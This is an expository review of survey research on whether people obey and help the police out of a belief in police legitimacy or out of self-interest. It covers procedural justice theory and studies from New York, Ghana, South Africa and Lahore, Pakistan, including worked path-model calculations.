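# Legitimacy, Self-Interest and Compliance Across Cultures

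## What does it mean to obey from legitimacy or from self-interest?

In the social sciences, legitimacy is the belief among people subject to an authority that it holds its power rightfully and has a claim to their obedience. (Philosophers often use the word to mean that a state actually meets standards of justice, whatever its citizens think of it.) Criminologists and psychologists study legitimacy because the police depend on much behaviour that they cannot force. Most people obey most laws when no officer is near, and the police need the public to report crimes, name suspects and give evidence.

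People may comply and cooperate with an authority because they see it as fair and legitimate (the normative account) or because of the benefits, results or penalties they expect (the instrumental account). American research since 1990 has mostly supported the normative account. Surveys in Ghana, South Africa, Pakistan and China have found a larger role for effectiveness, meaning how well people think the police prevent crime, catch offenders and respond to calls.

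Suppose a woman looks out of her window and sees two men prying open the shutter of the pharmacy across the road. She recognises one of them. She can call the police, in which case she may later have to identify him and give evidence in court, or she can do nothing.

On the instrumental account, she weighs whether a car will come in time, whether the case will get anywhere, and whether the man's friends will find out who rang. *Policing by Consent* (Jackson, Kuha and colleagues, 2012), a report on British survey data, mentions that a witness may fear reprisal, and that one who thinks the police are no good at fighting crime may conclude "what's the point?" On the normative account, she rings because she thinks the local police treat people decently and want roughly what she wants, so that helping them is the right thing to do. She might ring even if she expects nothing to come of it, while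 a neighbour who once watched officers humiliate her son might stay silent even if she is quite sure that a car would arrive in five minutes.

A witness may phone the police out of self-interest or because she sees them as legitimate, and these motives differ in what would stop her from calling. If she acts from self-interest, slower response times should deter her, and rude officers shouldn't matter much. If she acts from legitimacy, rudeness should deter her, and slow responses shouldn't matter much.

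### Four reasons for compliance

She might also ring because the pharmacist is a friend, which fits neither account very well. The choice between legitimacy and self-interest leaves out a good deal, and the criminologist Anthony Bottoms has drawn the best-known map of the rest. Bottoms (2002), in *Morality, Crime, Compliance and Public Policy*, separates four reasons why people comply with rules: prudence, obstruction, norms and habit. (His own labels are instrumental, constraint-based, normative, and habit or routine.)

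A stranger in a pub offers a man a nearly new phone at a tenth of its price. The man may turn it down because he fears the police will trace it (prudence), because he has no money on him (obstruction), because he thinks buying stolen goods is wrong (a normative reason), or because he never buys anything from strangers and hardly notices the offer (habit). In Bottoms's scheme, the normative reason can take three forms. The man may accept the norm, he may be attached to someone who would be ashamed of him, or he may regard the law as legitimate and obey it for that reason.

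Legitimacy is thus one branch of one of the four reasons for compliance, so evidence that people aren't calculating doesn't show that they act from legitimacy. In *Instrumental and normative pathways to compliance*, a Dutch study of moped drivers, Terpstra (2022) draws the most important distinction here, between personal morality and legitimacy. People who obey a law out of personal morality think the law itself is just, while those who obey out of legitimacy think the authority behind it has the right to make rules, and would obey even a rule they found pointless. Terpstra treats habit and obstruction as secondary, since a habit of obeying must have an origin and prison presupposes an earlier offence. That is partly reasonable, but a survey with no questions about habit can't measure how much compliance is habitual.

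The reasons can also work against one another. Bottoms (2019) describes an incentive scheme that the British government brought into English and Welsh prisons in the late 1990s. Prisoners had to earn privileges, such as extra family visits, by behaving well. They valued the privileges, so self-interest should have led them to behave better. Researchers who followed five prisons through the first year found no overall change in behaviour, while prisoners' ratings of staff fairness fell in all five. Most prisoners thought the scheme fair in principle but thought staff were using their new powers arbitrarily. Bottoms concludes that resentment of the unfairness cancelled the effect of the incentives, which is consistent with the ratings but not proven by them.

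The instrumental and normative accounts disagree about the relative weight of self-interest and legitimacy, not about whether self-interest matters. The instrumental account usually takes the form of deterrence theory, in which people weigh the certainty, severity and speed of punishment as they perceive them. Even Tom Tyler, the Yale psychologist who is the leading proponent of the normative account, accepts that deterrence can work. His review of the research, *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), concludes that it "can and frequently does" shape behaviour, chiefly through perceived certainty, but that it produces small gains in compliance at a high cost. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) similarly calls the assumption of self-interest narrow, not wrong.

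Whatever the weights, deterrence requires continued enforcement. As Bottoms points out, people subject to a policy that relies on calculation will go on calculating, and the effect of a police crackdown often fades after the officers leave. A sense of obligation should last longer, which is much of its attraction for governments.

### Procedural justice theory

Tyler's version of the normative account is called procedural justice theory. Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority treats people and reaches decisions, as distinct from the outcome. Jackson (2018), in *Norms, Normativity and the Legitimacy of Justice Institutions*, a review of the international evidence, lays the theory out as a chain:

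encounters with officers → beliefs about how the police act → legitimacy → compliance and cooperation

Suppose a police officer stopped the witness's car last year. He let her give her side of the story (researchers call this voice), applied the rule as he would to anybody (neutrality), spoke to her politely (respect), and seemed to care more about road safety than about his quota (trustworthy motives). He still gave her a ticket. According to the theory, the way he treated her affects her view of the police more than the ticket does. Encounters she hears about from friends and family also count.

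From encounters like this she forms beliefs about whether officers generally treat people fairly, keep to the law, work effectively, and share out protection, service and penalties fairly (distributive justice). These beliefs then shape her judgement of the institution. *Trust and legitimacy across Europe* (Jackson, Kuha and colleagues, 2013) calls the beliefs trust, to distinguish them from judgements of legitimacy. Trust concerns how officers do their job, and legitimacy concerns whether the police have a right to their power. People who see the police as legitimate, in turn, obey and help.

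Terpstra reports the usual explanation for why politeness matters so much, which comes from Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind. A police officer represents the community, so when he treats someone with respect, he in effect tells her that she is a valued member of it. People defer more readily to the authorities of a group in which they have standing. This is a claim about what people in general want from authority, not only Americans, so findings from Ghana or Pakistan are relevant to it.

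The instrumental account offers a rival explanation for nearly every link. It can also include legitimacy, which the police would earn by catching criminals. Two questions therefore need separate answers in any country. The first is whether people see the police as legitimate because they are fair or because they are effective. The second is whether people obey and help the police because they see them as legitimate or because they expect results and fear penalties.

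### The Chicago and New York studies

The evidence for the theory begins with Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. He asked about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and illegal parking, and measured legitimacy by how obligated people felt to obey the law and how much they supported the police and courts. Legitimacy predicted compliance even after he controlled for the perceived risk of getting caught, the disapproval of friends and family, personal morality, and background characteristics such as age and sex. Tyler concluded that people obey the law more because they believe legal authorities are legitimate and generally fair than because they fear punishment.

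Sunshine and Tyler's 2003 New York study extended the test from compliance to cooperation and compared legitimacy with a wider range of instrumental explanations. In the spring and summer of 2001, the researchers mailed questionnaires to registered voters; only 22% replied, and the analysis covers 483 people. In the summer of 2002, after the attack on the World Trade Center, they surveyed a larger sample by telephone, with a response rate of 64%, and analysed 1,422 people's answers. Both surveys controlled for the perceived risk of punishment, police performance, distributive justice and demographic background.

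The table gives the main results as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.30 means that when the predictor rises by one standard deviation (the typical spread between people), the outcome rises by 0.30 of a standard deviation, with the other predictors held constant.

| What the survey predicts | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | legitimacy 0.22, risk 0.18 | legitimacy 0.14, risk 0.06 |
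| Cooperation with the police | legitimacy 0.30, performance 0.11 | legitimacy 0.26, risk 0.16 |
| Legitimacy | procedural justice 0.62, performance 0.20, distributive justice 0.11 | procedural justice 0.35, distributive justice 0.21, neighbourhood conditions 0.07 |

Legitimacy is the strongest predictor of behaviour in every cell, and procedural justice is the strongest predictor of legitimacy. When the researchers split the 2002 sample into white, African American and Hispanic respondents, they found the same general pattern in each group. This was early evidence that the theory applies across ethnic groups, although all three lived in the same city and dealt with the same police force.

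In 2001, though, fear of punishment predicted compliance nearly as well as legitimacy did. All the predictors together explained only 9% of the differences in compliance in 2001 and 8% in 2002. This is partly because nearly everyone in the first survey claimed to obey almost all the time (an average of 5.3 on a six-point scale), which left little variation to explain. The founding studies found that legitimacy matters more than self-interest, but later summaries sometimes confuse this with the claim that self-interest hardly matters.

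### Two parts of legitimacy, two kinds of behaviour

Jackson notes that the New York legitimacy score combined trust in the police, pride in them and a felt obligation to obey. Many later researchers divided legitimacy into two parts.

One part of legitimacy is the duty to obey, the feeling of being morally bound to follow an authority's instructions. A typical survey item says that people should do what the police tell them even when they disagree. This duty depends on who gives the order, not on what the order is. The other part is normative alignment, the belief that the authority shares one's sense of right and wrong. Jackson, Bradford and colleagues added this part, which they called moral alignment, in *Compliance with the law and policing by consent* (2012), with Britain in mind. They argued that the British see an officer less as an agent of the law than as a citizen in uniform who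 keeps order, so respect for the police may rest on shared values as much as on deference. They borrowed the idea from the political theorist David Beetham, who held that people grant legitimacy to institutions partly because they see their own values in them. Researchers still dispute whether these two parts are the right ones, and whether people who agree with a duty item feel morally bound to obey or merely resigned to it.

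The split matters because the theory has to explain both compliance, which is obeying the law or an order, and cooperation, which is helping an authority, whether asked to or not. The man who declines the phone complies by doing nothing. The woman at the window cooperates by calling, since she could draw the curtain without breaking any rule but takes the trouble voluntarily.

A duty to obey explains the man's conduct more easily than the woman's. If he thinks he ought to follow the law, he has a reason to comply, but nobody has ordered her to do anything. Jackson asks why a readiness to defer would lead anyone to go out of her way, and the evidence he reviews mostly supports his doubt. Among adolescents in Jamaica, felt obligation did not predict willingness to cooperate with the police, and a study in Trinidad and Tobago found only a weak link that could have been due to chance. Where researchers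 have measured both duty and normative alignment, alignment has tended to predict cooperation better. This is plausible, since people help those they take to be on their side.

Self-interest also works differently on compliance and cooperation. The obvious self-interested reason to comply is the risk of punishment. Witnesses are not punished for failing to come forward, so the self-interested reason to cooperate is usually the hope that the police will achieve something. Jackson, Kuha and colleagues analysed British data from 2,422 people interviewed for the European Social Survey. Confidence in police effectiveness was associated with a higher perceived risk of getting caught, and through it with a slightly lower chance of having bought stolen goods. The belief that buying them is wrong had a relatively strong effect, and alignment with the police had a separate effect. For cooperation,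 the strongest path ran from bad encounters with officers, through doubts about their fairness, to weaker alignment and less willingness to help. Evidence that legitimacy explains compliance therefore does not show that it also explains cooperation.

### How a survey weighs the two accounts

A survey can compare the witness with other people, but it cannot observe her motives directly. Researchers ask a large sample several questions on each topic and combine the answers into scores for fairness, effectiveness, legitimacy and willingness to cooperate. They then estimate how strongly each of the first three scores predicts cooperation among people with similar scores on the other two. The method depends on having some respondents who rate the police high on one score and low on another, such as those who think the police are effective but unfair. In *Trust in the Police and the Criminal Courts*,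 the design document for the European Social Survey's questions on policing, Jackson, Hough and colleagues expected to find such people, and expected the correlation between perceived effectiveness and perceived fairness to differ from country to country.

Most studies go a step further and estimate a path model, in which one score can affect another along several routes. An effect is direct when it runs straight from a belief to the behaviour. It is mediated when it runs through something in between, as when fairness raises legitimacy and legitimacy raises cooperation. To get the size of a mediated effect one multiplies the coefficients along the route. The total effect is the direct effect plus the mediated one. (Whether any of these "effects" are causes is a further matter, since most of the surveys question people only once.)

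Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a survey in some city gives the following standardised coefficients, and finds no direct effect of fairness on cooperation:

- fairness to legitimacy: 0.5
- effectiveness to legitimacy: 0.2
- legitimacy to cooperation: 0.4
- effectiveness directly to cooperation: 0.3

Fairness affects cooperation only through legitimacy, so its total effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Effectiveness has an indirect effect of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 through legitimacy and a direct effect of 0.30, for a total of 0.38. Effectiveness therefore has the larger total effect on cooperation, even though fairness has the larger effect on legitimacy (0.5 versus 0.2).

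Researchers could correctly report from this city that procedural justice is the main source of police legitimacy, that people help the police because the police get results, and that legitimacy has the largest single coefficient on cooperation. The ranking of fairness and effectiveness depends on the direct path from effectiveness to cooperation. Had that path been 0.12 instead of 0.30, the total effects would have tied at 0.20. A model without a direct path would include only the part of effectiveness's influence that passes through legitimacy, which would rule out the instrumental account before anyone had looked at the data.

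New York's results resemble those of the invented city. In Sunshine and Tyler's path model for 2001, the coefficients are 0.74 from fairness to legitimacy, 0.15 from performance to legitimacy, 0.28 from legitimacy to cooperation, and 0.16 from performance directly to cooperation. Multiplying along the indirect paths and adding the direct one gives nearly equal total effects on cooperation, 0.21 for fairness and 0.20 for performance. The 2002 survey, which is the better one, seems to favor fairness, since performance no longer predicted cooperation once the other factors were held constant. But the perceived risk of punishment now did, at 0.16, and a belief that lawbreakers usually get caught may just reflect a belief that the police are good at their job.

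## What did surveys in Ghana and South Africa find?

In the New York surveys, fairness and police performance influenced cooperation almost equally. In a survey in Accra, Ghana, performance had more influence than fairness, and researchers have since interpreted the results in different ways.

Ghana's police start from a much worse position than New York's. The colonial force helped extract crops and minerals at gunpoint, and soldiers intervened in politics five times between 1957 and 1992. In *A Multidimensional Model of Police Legitimacy*, Tankebe, Reisig and Wang cite the 2013 Global Corruption Barometer, which scored perceived police corruption at 4.7 in Ghana and 3.3 in the United States, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). They also cite a United Nations study in which more than four in five Ghanaian victims of robbery or assault had not gone to the police.

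### The Accra survey

In the summer of 2006, the Cambridge criminologist Justice Tankebe sampled seven of 1,724 census areas, picked about 60 households in each, and chose one adult at random from every household. Of the 450 people selected, 374 (83%) returned a questionnaire, a much higher response rate than in either New York survey. *Self-Help, Policing, and Procedural Justice* (Tankebe, 2009) reports that the respondents were 31 years old on average and that 53% said they had been victims of crime in the past year. The British Crime Survey's figure at the time was 23%.

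The sample has weaknesses. Tankebe sometimes left the questionnaire at the house and collected it later, so he couldn't be sure who had filled it in. The sample also had too many men and too many educated people, though he corrected for sex by weighting. People in the same neighbourhood share a police station and experience the same local crime, so surveying 374 people from seven areas provides less information than surveying 374 people from all over the city would.

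In *Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana*, Tankebe (2009) tested the legitimacy scale that Sunshine and Tyler had used in New York, which adds answers about trust in the police to answers about the duty to obey them. The scale didn't work because the two sets of answers had no statistically significant relationship, meaning that chance could easily have produced any link between them. The sum of two unrelated scores is hard to interpret, since someone who trusts the police but feels no duty to obey them can get the same total as someone who feels bound to obey but doesn't trust them.

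A taxi driver who pays off the officers at a checkpoint may well agree that people should do what the police tell them, because he has seen what happens to drivers who don't. Tankebe concluded that researchers need to ask why people consent before counting a felt obligation as legitimacy. He measured legitimacy by trust alone.

*Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana* found that "utilitarian factors such as perceptions of current police effectiveness" predicted people's willingness to help the police. Accra residents who thought the police were good at fighting crime were more willing to cooperate with them. Tankebe attributed this to the force not yet having reached a minimum threshold of effectiveness.

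Jackson, Asif and colleagues (2014), in *Corruption and police legitimacy in Lahore, Pakistan*, describe the same study differently. They call the research from Ghana, South Africa and the Caribbean "broadly supportive of procedural justice theory". They report that perceived fairness and perceived effectiveness predicted trust in the Accra police equally well, but that fairness better predicted the duty to obey. Fairness affected cooperation only through legitimacy, consistent with the theory, while effectiveness also affected it directly.

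These descriptions are compatible. If fairness and effectiveness predicted trust equally well, their indirect effects on cooperation through trust were also equal, and effectiveness had the larger total effect because it also predicted cooperation directly. Fairness could in principle make up the difference through the duty to obey, but Tankebe and colleagues list the Accra study among those in which duty had no influence on cooperation.

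The two summaries each give part of the finding from Accra. Fairness encouraged cooperation in the way the theory describes, as Jackson and colleagues say, but results mattered more, as Tankebe says.

### Trust and mob violence

Tankebe published two more papers from the Accra household survey, and fairness is a stronger predictor in both. They are not independent evidence, since they use the same people's answers to the same questionnaire, but they show that the importance of fairness depends on which attitude is being explained.

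Tankebe (2008), in *Police Effectiveness and Police Trustworthiness in Ghana*, asked what made people trust the police. Perceived effectiveness increased trust both directly and indirectly, because people who thought the police effective also tended to think them fair. Tankebe concluded that a force that keeps neighbourhoods safe may still win little trust if its officers keep treating people badly. However, people whom officers have treated well may be more inclined to think the police effective against crime, in which case some of the effect that the model attributes to effectiveness is due to fairness. Researchers can't determine which came first from a survey that questions people only once.

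The other paper is about vigilantism. In Ghanaian cities, crowds sometimes chase and beat people they suspect of stealing, and many onlookers approve. The usual explanation is an instrumental one, that people turn to the mob because the police can't protect them. Tankebe tested this explanation by adding possible predictors of support for vigilantes in stages.

He began with background characteristics such as age and education, then added views of police performance. Perceived effectiveness had a coefficient of −0.078, small enough to be due to chance, and personal experience of police corruption didn't predict support for vigilantes either. People who thought police leaders were doing something about corruption were less supportive (−0.162). In the next stage he added fairness. People who thought the police treated citizens respectfully were less supportive of vigilantes (−0.177), but fair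 decision-making and distributive fairness made no detectable difference. Last he added trust in the police, which had the largest coefficient (−0.395). With trust in the model, the coefficient for respectful treatment shrank to −0.070. One would expect this if disrespectful treatment reduces trust in the police and lower trust increases support for vigilantes.

Police effectiveness did not predict support for vigilantes even before trust or fairness was added to the model. This makes it harder to defend the instrumental account by arguing that controlling for trust hid the effect, though Tankebe's 2008 paper implies that effectiveness also works through trust. With 374 people, the survey could still have missed a small effect. Tankebe adds that vigilante violence is concentrated in Accra, Kumasi and Tema, the cities where the police presence is strongest. This seems to count against the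 idea that mobs fill a gap left by absent officers, though big cities also have more thieves.

The same people weigh police effectiveness when they consider helping the police but ignore it when they judge a mob. One plausible reason is that reporting a crime takes time and may bring reprisals, so it makes sense to ask whether it will achieve anything. Approving of a beating takes no effort and carries no risk, and it lets people express what they think of the police. Tankebe interprets vigilantism partly as a symbolic protest against officers who humiliate people. His full model explains only 20% of the variation in support for vigilantism, so most of the variation is due to other factors.

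### Students, drivers and emigrants

The Accra survey was not also run in the United States, so any comparison with New York relies on different questionnaires. Tankebe and colleagues tried to fix this by surveying students in both countries in 2010 and 2011. They gave nearly identical questionnaires to nine classes at a university in the American Southwest and one large class in Ghana. Almost everyone took part, and the main analysis covers 516 Americans and 428 Ghanaians. The students reported how likely they were to report crimes or testify, and how often they had broken various laws in the previous six months.

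The legitimacy score in this study follows a definition of Tankebe's that treats effectiveness as a component of legitimacy, alongside lawfulness and both kinds of fairness. When Boafo (2023) interviewed him about falling trust in Ghana's police, Tankebe listed effective protection from violence and from threats to constitutional rights first among the things citizens expect. Because the score combines these components, the study can't compare fairness with effectiveness, but it can show how closely legitimacy in this broad sense and the duty to obey are associated with behaviour in each country.

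The figures in the table are unstandardised. Each gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a one-point rise in the predictor. An asterisk marks figures that could be due to chance.

| Predictor and outcome | US students | Ghanaian students |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and cooperation, duty left out | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Legitimacy and cooperation, duty held constant | 0.14* | 0.30 |
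| Duty and cooperation, legitimacy held constant | 0.35 | 0.23* |
| Legitimacy and compliance, duty left out | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Legitimacy and compliance, duty held constant | 0.23 | 0.15* |
| Duty and compliance, legitimacy held constant | 0.20 | 0.11* |

Legitimacy was equally strongly associated with cooperation in Ghana and the United States. Among the Americans, the duty to obey accounted for most of this association, whereas among the Ghanaians legitimacy kept most of its effect when the researchers held duty constant. The Ghanaian results on compliance look bad for the theory, because neither legitimacy nor duty had a statistically significant effect when both were in the model. Tankebe and colleagues infer that legitimacy may contribute less to law-abiding behaviour in some societies than in others.

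They may be right, but the last rows of the table are poor evidence for it. The Ghanaian estimate of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.06 to 0.36, which easily includes the American estimate of 0.23. A result can be significant in one country and not in another even if the true effect is the same in both. The simple correlations are better evidence. Legitimacy and compliance correlated at 0.34 among the Americans and 0.11 among the Ghanaians, and duty and compliance at 0.36 and 0.11. The researchers tested the gap in the duty correlations and found it statistically significant.

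Even this gap may be partly due to differences in the questions. The Americans reported traffic offences, drug use and buying stolen goods, among other things, while the Ghanaians reported bribery, vandalism and illegal downloads. Littering and making noise at night are on the American list but aren't against the law in Ghana. Tankebe and colleagues think the mismatch is harmless because, in theory, legitimacy affects all forms of compliance. But seeing the police as legitimate might well restrain a driver about to jump a red light more than a student illegally downloading files alone. The Ghanaian compliance scale was also less reliable than the American one, and measurement error weakens correlations.

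In Ghana, all the predictors together explained only 6% of the variation in cooperation and 11% of the variation in compliance. Tankebe and colleagues suggest that self-interest, habit or fear may matter more there, but their models include no measure of these. In *Cooperation with the Police Against Corruption*, Tankebe (2019) later criticised researchers in this field for assuming that deterrence is irrelevant.

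Corruption may be one of the missing influences. *Traffic violations and cooperative intentions among drivers*, a study of commercial drivers in Ghana, found that those with personal or second-hand experience of corruption admitted to more traffic violations. Perceived police fairness affected violations only in combination with such experience. This fits either account of compliance, since a cheap bribe makes speeding cheaper and also lowers the driver's opinion of the officer who takes it. *Public confidence in the police* (2018) surveyed three residential areas in Sekondi-Takoradi, Ghana, and found that instrumental factors played the larger part in residents' confidence in the police.

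Pryce (2014), in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and Cooperation With Police*, surveyed 304 Ghanaian immigrants in the United States and found that perceived effectiveness was the main influence both on whether they saw the American police as legitimate and on whether they would cooperate. *Procedural Justice, Obligation to Obey, and Cooperation with Police*, a journal article also on Ghanaian immigrants, found that fairness increased their sense of duty to obey and effectiveness did not, but effectiveness was still the strongest influence on cooperation.

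The two works also differ over how much of this the immigrants brought with them. Pryce found that views of the police back home influenced views of the American police, while the article found that such views had no influence on duty or cooperation. Even in a country whose police have a better reputation, the immigrants continued to give great weight to results, so the failings of Ghana's police today can't be the whole reason.

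### Crime victims in Trinidad and Tobago

If poverty, violence and corrupt police make a country's citizens utilitarian, the Accra result should appear in other such places. Kochel, Parks and Mastrofski (2013), in *Examining Police Effectiveness as a Precursor to Legitimacy and Cooperation with Police*, looked for it in Trinidad and Tobago. They interviewed recent victims of burglary, robbery or assault and examined whether their decisions to report the crime were associated with their views of police effectiveness or police legitimacy.

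The results favoured the normative account. Victims who saw the police as legitimate and fair were more likely to have reported the crime, while a high opinion of police effectiveness had no significant effect by itself. This is a stiffer test than Tankebe's in one respect, because the outcome is a decision that people actually faced, whereas respondents in a survey of the general public mostly say what they would do. The setting should also suit the instrumental account, because a burglary victim, for example, wants her property back and has more reason than a bystander to care whether the police are effective.

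The timing of the interviews weakens the test, though. The researchers asked victims about the police after the crime, when some had already dealt with officers and others had not. A victim who reports a burglary, meets a courteous officer and never gets her property back may think the police fairer and less effective than she did before. That would produce the pattern that Kochel and colleagues found, even if she had called the police hoping for results. It is also unclear whether victims reported crimes out of duty, since the other Trinidadian study that Jackson reviewed found a weak link between obligation and cooperation.

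Kochel and colleagues say their findings from Trinidad differ from those in Ghana and discuss possible reasons. A summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance wrongly presents the Trinidadian findings as generalisable to Ghana.

There may not be a single Trinidadian pattern either. *Legitimacy judgments in neighborhood context* (2017), which uses nearly 3,000 surveys from Trinidad and Tobago, found that the conditions that promote legitimacy vary between neighbourhoods. If the relative importance of fairness and effectiveness can change within one small country, a survey of seven areas of Accra is weak evidence about Ghana as a whole, and even weaker evidence about developing countries in general.

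### Results as a source of legitimacy in South Africa

Research in South Africa has concentrated on how beliefs about the police relate to their legitimacy, the step before compliance. Using a nationally representative survey, Bradford, Huq and colleagues (2014) found in *What price fairness when security is at stake?* that fairness played a key role in police legitimacy there too, but that South Africans placed "greater emphasis" on police effectiveness and on their worries about crime.

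*South Africans place emphasis on fairness, effectiveness and security* (Jackson and Bradford, 2012), an article for general readers about the same study, compares South Africans with people in the United States and Britain, who give effectiveness and security far less weight. That could be true even if fairness were still the stronger influence within South Africa. But Jackson and colleagues also report a result that is more damaging to the view that fairness matters most. Within the South African sample, effectiveness correlated more strongly than fairness did with both the duty to obey and the belief that the police act morally.

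South Africa departed from the American pattern in a different way than Accra did. In Accra, fairness predicted the duty to obey better than effectiveness did, and effectiveness influenced cooperation directly rather than through legitimacy. In South Africa, effectiveness was a source of legitimacy. If a man in Johannesburg feels bound to obey the police because they caught the gang that was robbing his street, he obeys because he considers them legitimate, even though they earned that legitimacy by getting results. His case contradicts Tyler's view of where legitimacy comes from, but it fits his view that legitimacy leads people to obey.

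South Africans who thought the police were corrupt were less likely to see them as legitimate, and so were those who thought badly of the state as a whole. Jackson and Bradford take this to mean that police legitimacy depends partly on how well the government performs and how much people trust it. Views of the police may also affect views of the government. Hatungimana (2022), in *How people appraise their government*, points out that the African public has no direct information about what happens at the upper levels of government. People can see what the police do, and may judge the rest of the state by it.

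The Institute for Security Studies' *South Africa's police must prioritise trust* cites a 2022 report that only 27% of South African citizens had some trust in the police.

Boateng, Pryce and Abess (2022), in *Legitimacy and cooperation with the police*, used data from South Africa and Sierra Leone to test whether effectiveness is a stronger source of police legitimacy than procedural justice. They found that it was, although both had an effect. Legitimacy and procedural justice each directly predicted willingness to cooperate, but they do not name effectiveness as a direct predictor. In Accra, effectiveness had a separate effect on cooperation, while fairness worked only through legitimacy. The two studies therefore support nearly opposite explanations of why Africans help the police, and share only the finding that effectiveness matters in some way.

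### Differences within Africa

Larger datasets confirm that Africa has no single pattern. Boateng (2018), in *Policing legitimacy in Africa*, analysed answers from more than 40,000 people in 29 countries and found that police legitimacy varied significantly from country to country. The study used a multilevel model, which separates differences between countries from differences between people within them.

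Opinions of police conduct vary too. Afrobarometer, an independent research network, surveyed 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023. Its researchers summarized the results in *Corrupt, brutal and unprofessional*, published in The Conversation. People generally had a low regard for the police and widely saw them as corrupt and brutal, but in some countries people described them as helpful.

People still care how the police behave when crime is high. Krönke, Isbell and Kakumba (2024), in *Africans cite corruption and lack of professionalism among police failings*, recall the protests across Nigeria in late 2020 against the brutality and impunity of the Special Anti-Robbery Squad, a unit set up to catch violent criminals.

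*Police Legitimacy in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a thesis that draws on about 43,000 respondents in 27 countries, is the most direct test across the continent of whether fairness is a source of police legitimacy everywhere. Both fairness and effectiveness mattered overall, but not in every country, and some results contradicted the theories' predictions. The thesis measures legitimacy by the duty to obey, moral alignment with the police and the belief that they act lawfully. These three were much more closely related in some countries than in others, so the mismatch between trust and duty that Tankebe found in Accra is probably not peculiar to Ghana.

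## What did studies in Pakistan find about corruption, results and trust?

In Lahore, the capital of Pakistan's Punjab province, trust in the police and a sense of duty to obey them were also separate attitudes. Trust seemed to depend mostly on whether people thought the police got results, and the sense of duty mostly on whether they thought the police were fair.

The British used the police in what is now Pakistan mainly to control the population, and after independence in 1947 the new country's elites took over the force largely unchanged. In a 2011 national survey, 54% of those who had dealt with the police in the past year said they had felt compelled to pay a bribe, compared with 15% of those who had dealt with the health department. Jackson and colleagues, who cite these figures in their article on Lahore, wanted to know how such experiences affect the legitimacy of the police.

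### The Lahore survey

The researchers picked two of Lahore's nine towns at random, Gulberg and Ravi, and drew 450 households from them. They completed 404 interviews, a response rate of 90%. Interviewers spoke to whichever adult was available, but 78% of the respondents were male, so the results mostly describe how men see the police.

Only 12% of respondents said they had never paid an officer or promised him a favour to overlook something unlawful they had done. Another 23% said they had done so rarely, 40% sometimes and 25% many times. Fewer than 4% agreed that the police respond promptly to calls about crime, and about as few agreed that officers treat everyone with respect. Six of the 404 respondents agreed that the Lahore police are trustworthy.

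The researchers measured legitimacy in two parts, the duty to obey and general trust. They defined trust as the belief that the police are honest and try to solve people's problems, and treated it as a sign of normative alignment. A model that merged trust and duty into one score fitted the answers poorly, so they kept the two separate. The table gives the standardised coefficients, with the other predictors held constant.

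| Predictor | Trust in the police | Duty to obey the police |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.63 | not significant |
| Procedural justice | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Experience of corruption | not significant | not significant |
| Variation explained | 77% | 11% |

The survey supports the instrumental account for trust, where the coefficient for effectiveness was nearly twice that for fairness, but the normative account for duty, where only fairness had a statistically significant effect.

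The result for duty is the less certain of the two. Jackson and colleagues report that corruption had an effect of −0.06 on duty through effectiveness. Since corruption had a coefficient of −0.44 on effectiveness, the coefficient of effectiveness on duty must be about 0.14 (0.06 divided by 0.44). The coefficient for fairness was only slightly larger, at 0.21, and with 404 respondents a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

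The researchers also didn't ask whether people obeyed the law or would report a crime. Their results concern where legitimacy comes from, and can't show whether legitimacy leads people in Lahore to comply or cooperate, or whether effectiveness influences cooperation directly, as it did in Accra.

### How corruption lowers trust

In the Lahore survey, experience of corruption had a stronger negative link with perceived police effectiveness (−0.44) than with perceived police fairness (−0.35). One might expect the opposite, because bribery favours people who can pay. For example, a constable in Ravi might take a few hundred rupees to let off a motorcyclist who ran a red light, when a man without the money would get a ticket.

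Effectiveness also mattered more for trust than fairness did, so corruption reduced trust mostly by lowering people's ratings of police effectiveness. Its effect on trust was −0.44 × 0.63 = −0.28 through effectiveness and −0.35 × 0.34 = −0.12 through fairness. Effectiveness therefore accounted for 70% of the total effect of −0.40. Among people who rated the police equally effective and equally fair, those with more experience of corruption did not trust them less.

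One plausible reason is that the motorcyclist assumes a burglar could bribe the constable too. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people who live with ineffective and dishonest police feel abandoned and come to believe the police are not on their side. If so, the motorcyclist is judging whose interests the police serve as well as what he gets from them, and his distrust is less purely instrumental than one would infer from the coefficient.

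Pakistani politicians, business leaders and media figures receive far more police protection than ordinary citizens, especially since the rise of terrorism. A shopkeeper who says that the police don't come when people need them may mean that they are busy guarding a minister. The survey didn't measure such complaints about distributive justice separately, so its effectiveness score may reflect some resentment of unfairness.

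The causal direction is also uncertain because the researchers asked about bribes for overlooking the respondent's own offences, such as speeding, assault or theft. Someone who already despises the police may be more willing to break the law and then offer money, so distrust could lead to bribery as well as result from it.

### When nearly everyone rejects the duty

About nine in ten respondents rejected each of the three statements about duty. They disagreed that people should do what the police tell them when they don't understand the reasons (88%), dislike how the police treat them (90%), or disagree with the decision (91%). Only 26 people accepted a duty to obey a decision they disagreed with.

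Because so few people accepted the duty, the model mostly compares people who answered "disagree" with those who answered "strongly disagree". The coefficient of 0.21 means that people who see the police as slightly less unfair reject the duty slightly less firmly. This is weak evidence that fair treatment would lead anyone to accept the duty.

Bunched answers also tend to weaken correlations, which may be one reason the model explained only 11% of the variation in duty. It can't be the main reason, because the answers about trust were just as bunched and the model explained 77% of their variation. The gap more likely arose because the trust questions were too similar to the questions the researchers used to predict trust. Their measure of trust included the statement that the police try to find the best solution for people's problems, and their measure of effectiveness included the statement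 that the police can always provide the help people need. In *Police Legitimacy and Support for Vigilante Violence in Pakistan*, Tankebe and Asif used the statement about the best solution to measure fairness.

The statements about duty are also strong, since agreeing with them means accepting that one should obey even an order one thinks wrong. A man can reject that and still pull over when an officer waves at him. If most people in Lahore do pull over, the survey suggests that few do so out of such an unconditional duty. Fear of a beating or a fine would be an obvious alternative explanation.

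### Corruption and support for vigilantes

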